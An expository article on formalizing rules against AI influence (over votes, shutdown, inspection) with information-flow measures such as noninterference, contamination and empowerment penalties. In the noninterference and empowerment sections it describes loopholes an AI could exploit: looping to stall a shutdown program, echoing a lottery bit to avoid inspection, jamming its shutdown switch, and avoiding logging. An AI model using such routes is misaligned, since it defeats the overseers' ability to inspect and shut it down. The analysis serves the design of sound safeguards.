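# Can Information-Flow Measures Define What an AI Must Not Influence?

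## What forbidden influence means and how it can be measured

Some rules for AI systems forbid them from influencing certain things, such as a user's political views, the people who decide whether to shut the system down, or the signal that rewards it in training. These rules are easy to write in English but hard to state precisely, because almost anything an AI does has some effect on the people around it. Information-flow measures are one attempt to make them precise. They are mathematical quantities, most of them from information theory, that measure how closely one variable depends on another. A few also distinguish dependence from one variable actually changing another. The protected variable is the thing the AI must not influence, and an influence channel is any route by which the AI's outputs can change it.

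One example is a news assistant, a chatbot that may answer questions about current events but must not shift how its users vote. The protected variable is the vote, and the influence channels are everything the assistant writes, including which facts it picks, what it puts first and what it leaves out. Real chatbots are already in a similar position. Just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

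### Effect, incentive and ability

"Must not influence the vote" could mean that the assistant has no effect on the vote, no incentive to affect it, or no ability to affect it. An assistant can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

An assistant has no effect on voting if its users vote as they would have without it. Accurate answers don't guarantee this. *AI's hidden bias* (Yale University, 2026) describes a study in which 1,912 participants read about two episodes of American protest, either in default summaries from OpenAI's GPT-4o or in the matching Wikipedia entries. Readers of the AI summaries expressed more liberal opinions about the events, although the information was accurate and nobody had prompted the model to persuade. The shift was small, roughly from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one.

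Taken literally, the demand also rules out things most people want from the news. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 4,088 Americans talked with one of six leading models. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. Of those who discussed general US political issues, 44% said the conversation had changed their views. The average shifts tended to resemble those in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, studies balanced material, questions experts and then answers the survey again. A user who changes her mind because she has learned what a bill contains has arguably gained something. So the operator of a news assistant must either tolerate some effect or name a baseline against which to measure it. Computer security has a strict version of the no-effect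 demand called noninterference, under which changing one party's inputs never changes what another party sees.

The demand for no incentive concerns what the assistant stands to gain. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, made this demand precise with diagrams in which arrows represent causation and one node, the utility, represents the score the agent maximizes. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can raise its utility by changing that variable. The diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the utility.

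Suppose the operator trains the news assistant to maximize reading time, and suppose partisans read more. The assistant's answers can then affect reading time by changing users' political views, so it may have an incentive to influence those views. Views also affect votes, but votes do not affect reading time, so by this criterion the assistant has no incentive to influence votes, even though they would still change along with views.

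Everitt and colleagues deliberately left side effects like this one out of their definition. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) explained when this is acceptable in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They called a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, as political beliefs are. They argued that removing the incentive to influence it makes a system safe only if it is also stable, meaning that unmotivated side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggested that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. The Yale result is limited evidence on this. One summary moved readers only slightly, but Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, noted that the effects could compound for people who consult chatbots often.

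An assistant has no ability to influence the vote if nothing it writes could shift it. The sure way to achieve this is to leave no causal path from the assistant to the vote. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) states formally that a decision does not causally influence an outcome if no path leads from the decision to the outcome. A chatbot that talks politics with voters has such a path, so the news assistant's ability to influence the vote is a matter of degree.

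AI models can have a large influence on people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models prompted to argue for British policy positions moved people's agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. A model limited to messages of about 51 words and delays of about 92 seconds did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. But those debaters still moved opinion by 9.7 points relative to a control conversation, so narrowing the communication channel reduced the model's ability to persuade but left much of it in place. Empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions could determine its future state, quantifies this kind of ability.

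An assistant with no ability to influence something has no effect on it and no instrumental control incentive, since both require a causal path. The converse does not hold. An assistant that has never changed a vote may still be able to, and a badly trained one may have an incentive that it fails to act on.

### Writing the rule and checking it

Specifying a prohibition and auditing it are separate tasks. A specification defines the protected variable, the restricted part of the AI's behavior, the baseline, and the quantity that must be zero or stay below some limit. An audit gathers evidence on whether a particular system complied. A specification can refer to things that no auditor will ever observe. For instance, it can compare how a person would vote with and without the assistant, even though ballots are secret and nobody can observe the same person voting under both conditions.

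Auditors therefore measure stand-ins, and their choice of stand-in can affect what they find. Surveying opinions is much easier than studying what people do, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites research in other fields in which effects on attitudes did not always match effects on behavior. An audit that only surveys opinions could miss an assistant's effect on voter turnout.

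The baseline matters as much. The Yale researchers compared AI summaries with Wikipedia, so their figures measure what the model's wording added to the effect of an encyclopedia's. Hewitt and colleagues used a chat about travel as the baseline, so their figures measure everything that a political conversation adds, including legitimate information. Neither choice is wrong, but the same news assistant could look harmless against the first baseline and influential against the second.

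The three demands also require different evidence. To check for an incentive, an auditor needs the training objective and a causal diagram, but may not need any data on users. To check for an effect, the auditor does need that data. To check for an ability, the auditor has to try to make the system exert as much of the forbidden influence as it can, since ordinary use may never reveal the ability. An audit on a finite sample can show only that an effect is probably smaller than some bound, not that it is exactly zero.

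### Entropy and mutual information

The basic quantity of information theory is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X.

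Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty that this knowledge brings. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, give the standard definition in two equivalent forms:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

Let X be a fair coin, and let Y copy X nine times in ten and show the opposite face otherwise. Y on its own is also a fair coin, so H(Y) = 1. Someone who has seen X still faces a one-in-ten chance that the copy failed. Writing H(0.1) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.1, the remaining uncertainty is

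$$H(0.1) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

and therefore I(X;Y) = 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits.

Inferring X from Y gives the same result. Heads on both occurs with probability 0.45, and Y shows heads with probability 0.5, so someone who sees heads on Y can infer heads on X with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The remaining uncertainty about X is again 0.47 bits, and the mutual information is again 0.53 bits. Mutual information is always the same in both directions because exchanging x and y in the sum above leaves it unchanged.

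The symmetry is a serious limitation for the news assistant, because the measure alone doesn't show whether the assistant influences its users or they influence it. Let X be the candidate an answer favors and Y the candidate the user votes for. A figure of 0.53 bits fits an assistant whose users follow its slant nine times in ten. It fits equally well an assistant that guesses each user's leaning and flatters it nine times in ten, without changing any votes.

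Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for someone who already knows a third variable Z:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z) = H(Y\mid Z) - H(Y\mid X,Z).$$

Conditioning on Z can lower or raise the mutual information. Suppose the assistant favors one of two candidates by coin flip, half of its users always vote for the favored candidate, and the other half always vote for the other candidate out of annoyance. Across all users, the slant and the vote are independent, so their mutual information is 0. If Z is the half each user belongs to, the slant determines the vote once Z is known, and the conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

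### Transfer entropy

One way to give dependence a direction is to use time. Transfer entropy, which Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced, is the amount by which one series' past helps predict another's next value, beyond what the second series' own past already tells. From a series X to a series Y it is

$$T_{X\to Y} = \sum p\big(y_{t+1}, y_t^{(k)}, x_t^{(l)}\big)\,\log_2 \frac{p\big(y_{t+1}\mid y_t^{(k)}, x_t^{(l)}\big)}{p\big(y_{t+1}\mid y_t^{(k)}\big)},$$

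where y_t^(k) stands for the last k values of Y up to time t, and x_t^(l) for the last l values of X. With one past value of each, the formula reduces to a conditional mutual information, as *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) notes:

$$T_{X\to Y} = I(Y_{t+1};X_t\mid Y_t).$$

Transfer entropy distinguishes the two assistants that mutual information could not. Suppose a fair coin flip sets the slant of the assistant's answers each week, and the user's voting intention the next week matches that slant nine times in ten. The transfer entropy is then 0.53 bits from slant to intention and zero from intention to slant. If the coin flip instead sets the user's intention and the assistant copies it equally reliably a week later, the two values are swapped.

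Transfer entropy still measures only how much one signal helps predict another. Schreiber applied it to the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient and found a stronger flow from heart to breathing than the reverse, but noted that both signals might be responding to a common external trigger.

### Intervention, causal effect and confounding

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside instead of observing the value X happens to take. For the news assistant, an experimenter intervenes by randomly choosing which answer a user sees. X has a causal effect on Y if intervening on X changes the distribution of Y. Confounding is dependence between two variables that comes from a shared cause, not from either affecting the other. For example, warm weather increases both ice-cream sales and the number of people in shorts.

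One variable can also have a strong causal effect on another while adding little to predictions of it. In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) measured both causal effect and transfer entropy in a cellular automaton, a row of two-state cells that update by a fixed rule from their own state and their neighbors'. The average transfer entropy from each cell to its right-hand neighbor was 0.08 bits, while a measure based on interventions gave 0.52. Much of the row had settled into a repeating pattern, where a cell's own past already predicted its next state. Its neighbor therefore added almost nothing to the prediction, but forcing the neighbor into another state would have changed the cell's next state. Similarly, if a news assistant kept a wavering voter loyal by sending the same message every week, the voter's intention would stay constant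 and the transfer entropy would be zero, even though the messages affected that intention.

### The analyst's choice of variables

Each of these quantities depends on which variables the analyst chose to include, and intervening on the system does not remove that dependence. In the example of followers and contrarians, an experimenter who sets the slant but measures only vote totals will find no causal effect, because the votes split evenly under either slant, even though the slant decides every individual vote. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) gives the same construction with random noise in place of the two groups. It treats the system's boundary, the scale of observation and the time horizon as parts of the experiment that the analyst must specify.

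The level of detail also matters when coding the AI's answers. An analyst who records only which candidate each answer names will miss influence that works through framing, which is how the Yale researchers explain the shift they found. Merging categories can lower mutual information but never raise it, so coarse coding tends to understate an assistant's influence.

Measured influence also depends on the time horizon. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months after the conversations and found that the models' effect on opinion was still detectable but much smaller. Two auditors of the same news assistant could therefore report quite different numbers and both be right if one measured at the end of the chat and the other on an election day months later.

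## Noninterference: the rule from computer security

The strict no-effect requirement dates from 1982, when Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference for computers shared by people with different security clearances. They wanted a guarantee that nothing a cleared user typed could change what an uncleared user saw. Their definition is still the usual starting point for work on information flow, and in most later measures that count leaked bits, it is the case of zero leakage.

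### The definition

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, restate the definition for a machine that receives a high input and a low input at each step and produces a high output and a low output. The high channels carry sensitive information, and the low channels belong to users who must not learn it. Let i be a sequence of input pairs and q(i) the sequence of output pairs that the machine q produces in response. Purging i of its high inputs leaves the low part, written i|_L, and purging the outputs in the same way leaves q(i)|_L. The machine satisfies noninterference if, for all input sequences i₁ and i₂,

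$$i_1|_L = i_2|_L \;\Rightarrow\; q(i_1)|_L = q(i_2)|_L.$$

So if two input histories differ only in their high inputs, low users must see the same thing in both.

A shared printer that numbers its jobs in order violates noninterference, even though it never shows anyone a secret document. A low user who prints twice gets job numbers 1 and 2, but gets 1 and 3 if a high user prints something in between. The low inputs are the same in both histories, but the low outputs differ. Giving each group its own counter would fix this.

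A machine that uses random numbers, as a chatbot does when it samples its words, can respond differently to identical inputs. Comparing single outputs would then prove nothing, so the probabilistic version compares distributions. Let Q(i) be the distribution over output sequences for the input i. The probability of a low output sequence ℓ is the total probability of all the full output sequences that contain it:

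$$\mu_i(\ell) = \sum_{o\,:\,o|_L=\ell} Q(i)(o).$$

Probabilistic noninterference requires μ to be the same for any two input sequences with the same low part. Suppose a machine holds a secret bit and flips a coin, then outputs the bit on heads and its opposite on tails. If the coin is fair, the machine passes, because the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the machine fails, because the definition doesn't allow even small differences.

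Unlike mutual information, noninterference has a direction. Tschantz and colleagues proved that a system violates it exactly when high inputs can have a causal effect on low outputs while the low inputs stay fixed. Jonathan Millen related noninterference to mutual information in 1987. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) summarizes his result as showing that noninterference is sufficient for the absence of information flow. The converse fails because an input that never varies has zero mutual information with the output, even if the machine would react to a change. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean made a related complaint about nondeducibility, a rival definition concerning what low users can infer about high inputs. He considered it a theory of information sharing rather than information flow.

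### From secrets to influence

Noninterference can express confidentiality, which restricts where secret data may go, and also integrity, which restricts what may affect trusted data. For integrity, the AI's messages replace the high inputs and the protected variable replaces the low output. Everything else that may legitimately affect the protected variable counts as a trusted input. Any two histories that differ only in the AI's messages must then give the protected variable the same value.

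For the news assistant, noninterference means that a user with the same newspapers, friends and earlier opinions would vote the same way whatever answers the assistant wrote. This includes answers it could write but never would, so noninterference rules out the ability to influence the vote as well as any actual effect.

A program can break the rule in two ways. The obvious one is an explicit flow, which copies untrusted data into a trusted variable:

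```
shutdown := ai_message
```

An implicit flow works through the program's choices instead:

```
shutdown := yes
if ai_message = "all clear" then shutdown := no
```

No line here copies the message into `shutdown`, but the message determines whether the second assignment runs. Information flows even when that assignment doesn't run. If the AI writes "warning", `shutdown` keeps a value that "all clear" would have changed. A tool that only tracks where untrusted data gets copied will miss this flow.

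Compilers can catch implicit flows by rejecting any assignment to a trusted variable inside a branch whose condition reads untrusted data. This is safe but crude, since it also rejects a program that sets `shutdown` to yes in both branches, even though the message can't affect the value.

Many checkers also use a weaker form of noninterference that ignores runs that never finish. For an AI that must not influence its own shutdown, this is a serious gap:

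```
while ai_message = "wait" do skip
shutdown := yes
```

This program passes the weaker test because `shutdown` is yes whenever the program finishes. But an AI can keep the program in its loop forever by writing "wait".

### Why one run is never enough

Suppose an auditor has the log of a single run, in which the AI wrote "all clear" and `shutdown` was set to no. The program with the implicit flow would produce this log, but so would a program that always sets `shutdown` to no, whatever the AI writes. Only the first violates noninterference, so the auditor cannot tell from the log whether the AI had any influence.

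*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of such rules. A trace is the record of one run. An ordinary property, such as never deleting a certain file, is a set of acceptable traces, so an auditor can check it one run at a time. Noninterference is a condition on how a system's runs relate to each other. The paper calls this kind of condition a hyperproperty and defines it as a set of trace properties.

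Two runs of a deterministic program prove a violation if they have the same trusted inputs but different AI messages and different results. Proving compliance is much harder because it means ruling out every such pair, usually by reasoning about the code. An auditor can never get such a pair for a voter, because she votes only once.

Engineers can lose noninterference even when they build a system correctly by ordinary standards. They often start with a loose specification and narrow it down. This is safe for ordinary properties because removing possible runs cannot add a bad one. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* warns that the same narrowing can make a secure system insecure. For example, a specification might allow `shutdown` to come out either way, whatever the AI writes. A program that copies the AI's message into `shutdown` produces only runs that the specification allows,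 but it gives the AI complete control over `shutdown`.

### Joining two safe systems

Noninterference can also fail when someone connects two systems that each satisfy it. For example, a weekly lottery might decide whether humans will inspect an AI. The lottery flips a fair coin, shows the AI the result as a 0 or a 1, accepts a bit in reply, and orders an inspection if the two differ. For any sequence of replies chosen in advance, the chance of an inspection each week is one half, so the lottery satisfies probabilistic noninterference. The AI's program satisfies it trivially because it has no trusted outputs. Once the two are connected, the AI can prevent every inspection by replying with the bit it was shown. The definition doesn't cover this case because it compares only input sequences fixed in advance, and the connection lets each input depend on earlier outputs.

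Tschantz and colleagues describe a similar problem on the web. Google might never use a piece of sensitive data to choose a visitor's ads, but still pass it to an advertiser. If the advertiser then changes what it sends to Google, the visitor's ads change too. Google can therefore satisfy noninterference on its own even though the combined system of Google and the advertiser violates it. Similarly, a news assistant that refused to discuss politics with voters could still influence them by helping a campaign write its leaflets. An analysis that treats the leaflets as a trusted input holds them fixed, so it misses this influence.

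### Why useful systems break the rule

A password checker reveals something each time it rejects a guess. *Belief in Information Flow*, by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, uses a checker that sets a flag to 1 if the guess matches the stored password and to 0 otherwise. If there are three equally likely passwords, a guess reveals about 0.92 bits on average. No redesign can remove this leak, because the checker's purpose is to distinguish right guesses from wrong ones. *Quantifying Dynamic Leakage* (2019) adds voting protocols and averaged scores to the cases where noninterference is too strict. An election result has to depend on the secret ballots. Applied to integrity, noninterference would likewise forbid a news assistant's useful effects along with its harmful ones.

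Security engineers usually respond by allowing exceptions at marked points. Declassification releases selected secret information, such as the password checker's yes-or-no answer. Endorsement is an explicit, recorded decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. For example, a shutdown system might ignore everything the AI writes except a status report that an engineer has read and signed. Systems that enforce noninterference on language-model agents need such exceptions too.

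Endorsement greatly weakens the guarantee. In the example, the AI still cannot affect the shutdown except through signed reports, but nothing limits how persuasive or misleading those reports are. If an engineer signs everything, the AI regains control over the shutdown. The exceptions also need protection. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, note that secure declassification requires integrity policies, because otherwise attackers could gain control over what gets released. By the same reasoning, the AI should not be able to choose which engineer reviews its report.

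### Counting the bits

An engineer can also allow a small flow and measure it, instead of marking exceptions. The standard measure of leakage is the conditional mutual information between secret inputs and public outputs, given the public inputs. For a deterministic program whose only input is the secret, this equals the entropy of the output. For example, a program that outputs the last 5 bits of a random 32-bit secret leaks 5 bits, and the other 27 remain unknown to an observer.

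In 2009 Geoffrey Smith showed that such figures can badly misrepresent the danger. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduces his argument, which compares two programs. Each has a secret S of 8k bits, where k is at least 2 and all values are equally likely, and writes a public output O. Call one the all-or-nothing program:

```
if S mod 8 = 0 then O := S else O := 1
```

The other, the partial-copy program, always copies the last k + 1 bits of the secret into O.

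The all-or-nothing program outputs 1 with probability 7/8. In the remaining cases it outputs the secret itself, which can take 2^(8k−3) values, each with probability 2^(−8k). Its leakage is

$$H(O) = \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2\tfrac{8}{7} + 2^{8k-3}\cdot 2^{-8k}\cdot 8k \approx k + 0.169 \text{ bits}.$$

The partial-copy program leaks k + 1 bits, slightly more than the all-or-nothing program, so the standard measure rates it as slightly less safe. For a 64-bit secret, where k = 8, the all-or-nothing program leaks 8.17 bits and the partial-copy program leaks 9. But the all-or-nothing program is far more dangerous, because it reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while an attacker who sees the partial copy must still guess the other 55 bits and succeeds with probability 1 in 2^55.

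Smith proposed measuring the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try, which he called vulnerability. Before the attacker sees the output, it is the probability of the likeliest secret. Afterwards, it is the average of that probability over the possible outputs:

$$V(S)=\max_s p(s), \qquad V(S\mid O)=\sum_o p(o)\max_s p(s\mid o).$$

Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which vulnerability increases, log₂ [V(S | O) / V(S)]. For a deterministic program and a uniformly distributed secret, it equals the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. With a 64-bit secret, the all-or-nothing program leaks about 61 bits by this measure, and the partial-copy program still leaks 9. *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* (Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2018) explains the difference between mutual information and min-entropy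 leakage by the attacker each assumes. For mutual information, the attacker can ask yes-or-no questions about the secret after seeing the output, while for min-entropy leakage the attacker has a single guess.

Measuring harm by an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try is still narrow. Smith compared the all-or-nothing program with one that always reveals everything except the last three bits. Both have a min-entropy leakage of about 61 bits for a 64-bit secret, but the all-or-nothing program usually reveals almost nothing, while the other always narrows the secret to eight candidates.

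G-leakage handles such differences by letting the analyst choose what each guess is worth. A gain function g(w, s) assigns a value between 0 and 1 to making the guess w when the secret is s. The attacker picks the guess with the highest expected gain, so

$$V_g(S)=\max_w\sum_s p(s)\,g(w,s), \qquad V_g(S\mid O)=\sum_o p(o)\max_w\sum_s p(s\mid o)\,g(w,s),$$

and the leakage is again the logarithm of the ratio, log₂ [V_g(S | O) / V_g(S)]. If only an exact guess has any value, this is min-entropy leakage. Suppose instead that the attacker needs only the right block of eight consecutive values, perhaps because a lock allows eight attempts. The program that hides three bits then leaks 61 bits, because the attacker always succeeds. The all-or-nothing program leaks about 58, because the attacker succeeds only about one time in eight.

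All of these measures average over a program's possible outputs. One run in eight of the all-or-nothing program reveals all 64 bits, and the other seven reveal about 0.19 bits each. *Quantifying Dynamic Leakage* distinguishes the average, which suits checking a program in advance, from dynamic leakage, the amount that one particular output reveals. A monitor deciding whether to stop a run needs the dynamic figure, but Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025) consider its theory less mature in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*. The distinction would also matter for the news assistant, because a tiny average effect on voters could hide a large effect on a few.

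### Contamination and suppression

In *Quantification of Integrity*, Clarkson and Schneider adapted the leakage formula to untrusted influence. Their contamination is the information about untrusted inputs that a user can learn from the trusted inputs and outputs:

$$C = I(U_{in};T_{out}\mid T_{in}).$$

This is the standard leakage formula with "untrusted" in place of "secret" and "trusted" in place of "public". They also defined suppression, which measures lost information. Channel suppression, H(T_in | T_out), is the information about the trusted input that is missing from the trusted output. Program suppression is the information about the correct output, as defined by a specification, that is missing from the trusted output.

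A program can have either contamination or suppression without the other. Let t be a trusted bit and u an untrusted one. A program that outputs the pair (t, u) has contamination but no suppression, because t can still be read from the output. A program that outputs t xor u, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, has both. If u is instead random noise generated by the program itself, the xor program has suppression but no contamination.

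One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a program that adds up an array but reads one element too many, from memory that an attacker may have filled. If the array held ten ballots, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the extra element were a random 0 or 1, the program suppression would be about 0.93 bits. It is less than one bit because some totals reveal every value. A total of 0, for instance, means that every ballot and the attacker's value are 0. Chothia, Novakovic and Singh later extended an existing tool to calculate contamination and suppression for programs in a small language.

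To see how well these measures would fit an AI's influence, let t be the candidate a voter would choose on her own, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let u be the AI's message, also 0 or 1. The table covers two kinds of voter, who both keep their own choice when the message is 0. When the message is 1, the first kind reverses her choice, so her vote is t XOR u, and the second always votes for candidate 1, so her vote is t OR u. Maximum contamination is the largest value contamination can take across all ways of choosing the message.

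| The vote | The AI's message | Votes changed | Contamination | Channel suppression | Maximum contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t xor u | 0 or 1 at random | Half | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| t xor u | Always 1 | All | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| t or u | Always 1 | Half | 0 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |

An AI that reverses every vote scores zero on both contamination and suppression. Contamination is zero because a message that never varies carries no information. Suppression is zero because anyone who knew about the reversal could work out each voter's original choice. Clarkson and Schneider accept this for programs, where a user who knows that an output's bits are in reverse order can reverse them again. The reasoning fails for voting because election officials count the reversed votes without changing them back.

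Maximum contamination is positive in all three cases, so it best fits a rule against the ability to influence. Clarkson and Schneider linked it to channel capacity but left its interpretation to future work. They also describe a related measure by Newsome, McCamant and Song, who quantified an attacker's influence as the logarithm of the number of outputs the attacker can produce. In the xor case, an AI that always sent the message 0 would change no votes but still have a maximum contamination of 1 bit. For a rule about actual effects, an auditor would therefore do better to compare votes with and without the AI's messages.

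No measure in the table accounts for the stakes, so one bit of contamination counts the same in a safe seat as in a tied one. G-leakage offers a way to weight by value, but its formula doesn't transfer directly. With the roles reversed, it would measure what an observer gains by guessing the AI's message from the vote, whereas the harm is the change to the vote.

An advantage of program suppression is that it can distinguish help from interference. Suppose a voter knows which policies she wants but mixes up the two candidates one time in ten. If the specification is the vote that matches her preferences, her actual vote suppresses about 0.47 bits. An assistant that corrects her mistakes reduces this to zero, but noninterference would forbid the correction. However, somebody has to write the specification. This is easy for a sum of ten numbers, but for a vote it means deciding what the voter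 would have chosen if she had understood everything correctly, and an operator with the authority to decide that could justify a great deal of influence.

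## Penalizing an agent's empowerment

Maximum contamination, the measure in the last section that best fitted a rule against the ability to influence, is a channel capacity. AI researchers use the same kind of quantity for agents that act in the world, where they call it empowerment and usually want more of it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggested penalizing it instead, to keep an AI out of positions where it could easily do damage. For example, they would want a cleaning robot to leave its water bucket outside a server room, even if it had no plan to pour the water out there.

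### The measure and the penalty

An agent's empowerment in state s is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing its next n actions could create between those actions and the state that follows:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid s).$$

In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) define the channel by interventions on the actions, so confounding does not count as influence. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. If outcomes are noisy, a standard algorithm computes it by starting with all actions equally likely and repeatedly shifting probability toward those whose outcomes differ most from the average.

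Suppose a robot is locked in a room of four squares, and only its position matters. It can reach four states, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With a key, it could also reach 12 squares outside within the same number of steps, which would raise its empowerment to log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

The penalty subtracts a multiple of the agent's empowerment from the task reward r, leaving r − β𝓔ₙ, where β is the penalty per bit. Holding the key then lowers the robot's reward by an extra 2β per step, so it should pick up the key only if the task reward makes up for that loss. Researchers usually reward empowerment instead of penalizing it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions agents that learned to avoid walls and pick up keys this way, and *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) uses empowerment as a training signal before an agent has any task.

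### Why the penalty uses capacity

Penalizing the mutual information between what the agent actually does and what happens next would be simpler, but a news assistant could avoid that penalty by sending every reader the same message, even if the message changed every reader's mind. A message that never varies carries no information, which is also why the AI that reversed every vote in the last section had zero contamination.

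Capacity avoids this problem because it covers messages the assistant could have sent. Suppose every reader would vote for one candidate if the assistant stayed silent, and for the other if it sent the message. The capacity is then 1 bit, no matter how rarely the assistant is silent.

The problem extends to agents whose behavior looks varied. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that once an agent's goal is known, there is no information flow from its actions to outcomes if it pursues that goal without randomness. A competent agent with one fixed goal could therefore transform its surroundings and still score zero on observed information flow.

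The drawback of capacity is that it doesn't depend on what the agent chooses to do. An honest assistant and a propagandist with the same readers and text box have the same empowerment. The penalty can affect an agent's choices only through how much empowerment those choices leave it with afterward. It might discourage the news assistant from making users dependent on it, but it gives no direct reason to prefer a balanced answer to a slanted one.

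General empowerment also counts influence over everything, including things the agent is supposed to change. One remedy is to measure only the channel capacity from the agent's actions to the protected variable. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) provides a way to do this with a "sensor" that selects which components of the future state count. For a penalty, the designer must control this sensor. Empowerment as originally defined covers only effects the agent can perceive, so a penalized agent could lower its score by avoiding observing its effects.

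### The power switch, the bystander and the vase

Amodei and colleagues said their idea of penalizing empowerment would not quite work as written, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control outcomes, not how much the outcomes matter. Suppose an agent can press a button that cuts the power to a million houses. It can either press the button or not, so its empowerment over the power supply is at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, the same as for a switch that controls a desk lamp.

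This objection is serious for persuasion, which is imprecise but can reach many people. Suppose one message makes each voter choose candidate A with probability 0.52 and another with probability 0.48. The capacity from message to vote is 1 − H(0.48), about 0.001 bits per voter. But in an electorate of a million, switching from one message to the other moves about 40,000 votes and almost certainly changes the winner. If the protected variable is the winner instead of the individual vote, the capacity is almost 1 bit.

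The second objection is that empowerment can also be high when the agent affects very little. If someone nearby writes down everything the agent does, each sequence of actions leaves a different record, so empowerment reaches its maximum even if nothing else changes. A robot with five possible actions per step has 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences over five steps. In the locked room it has 2 bits of empowerment, but with a note-taker present it has log₂ 3,125, or about 11.6 bits. Operators of AI systems routinely keep logs, so this penalty would give an AI a reason to avoid being monitored. Measuring only the agent's influence on the protected variable, such as a vote, solves this problem because the notebook is not part of that variable, but the power switch still counts as 1 bit.

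The third objection is that an agent may destroy something to lose the option of destroying it later. Suppose the robot can reach four squares and could also break a vase on the way. It has eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits of empowerment. Once the vase is broken, four outcomes remain, or 2 bits, so breaking it early lowers the penalty by β on every later step.

Restricting the measure to the protected variable makes this worse in some cases. If an AI jams its shutdown switch in the "on" position, nothing it does afterwards can change the switch, so its empowerment over the switch falls to zero. Similarly, a news assistant would have less empowerment over a voter after turning her into an unshakable partisan. The penalty is lowest when the protected variable can no longer change, regardless of who fixed it or at what value.

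Amodei and colleagues still found the example encouraging, because it showed that a simple information-theoretic quantity could capture a very general notion of influence. They left the search for better variants to future research.

### The time horizon

The designer must also choose n, the number of steps to look ahead. Salge and colleagues point out that with n = 1, an agent in a locked room whose walls are one step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. They also reproduce an example of a maze with 100 squares, where the agent can move in four directions or stay put. At five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (about 11 reachable squares) in the most cramped squares to 5.52 bits (about 46) in the most central. At 100 steps, the agent can reach every square from every other, so empowerment is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, everywhere.

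A penalty would therefore fail at both extremes. With a very short horizon, the key adds nothing to the penalty because the robot can't get through the door in time. With a very long one, every position gets the same penalty, so the robot has no reason to prefer any of them. An agent could exploit an intermediate horizon by staying just outside it. With a five-step horizon, for example, the robot can wait six steps from the power switch without penalty. Longer horizons also take much more computation, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially. With five available actions, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 steps.

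For the news assistant, a horizon of one conversation would miss trust that builds over months, but one of several years would include so many other influences on the voter that nobody could estimate the channel with any confidence.

### Weighting outcomes by their stakes

An obvious repair for the power switch is to weight outcomes by how much they matter, as g-leakage does for leaked secrets. Let w(S) be the harm in state S. A designer could penalize the gap between the most and the least expected harm the agent could cause:

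$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[w(S)\mid do(a)]-\min_a \mathbb{E}[w(S)\mid do(a)].$$

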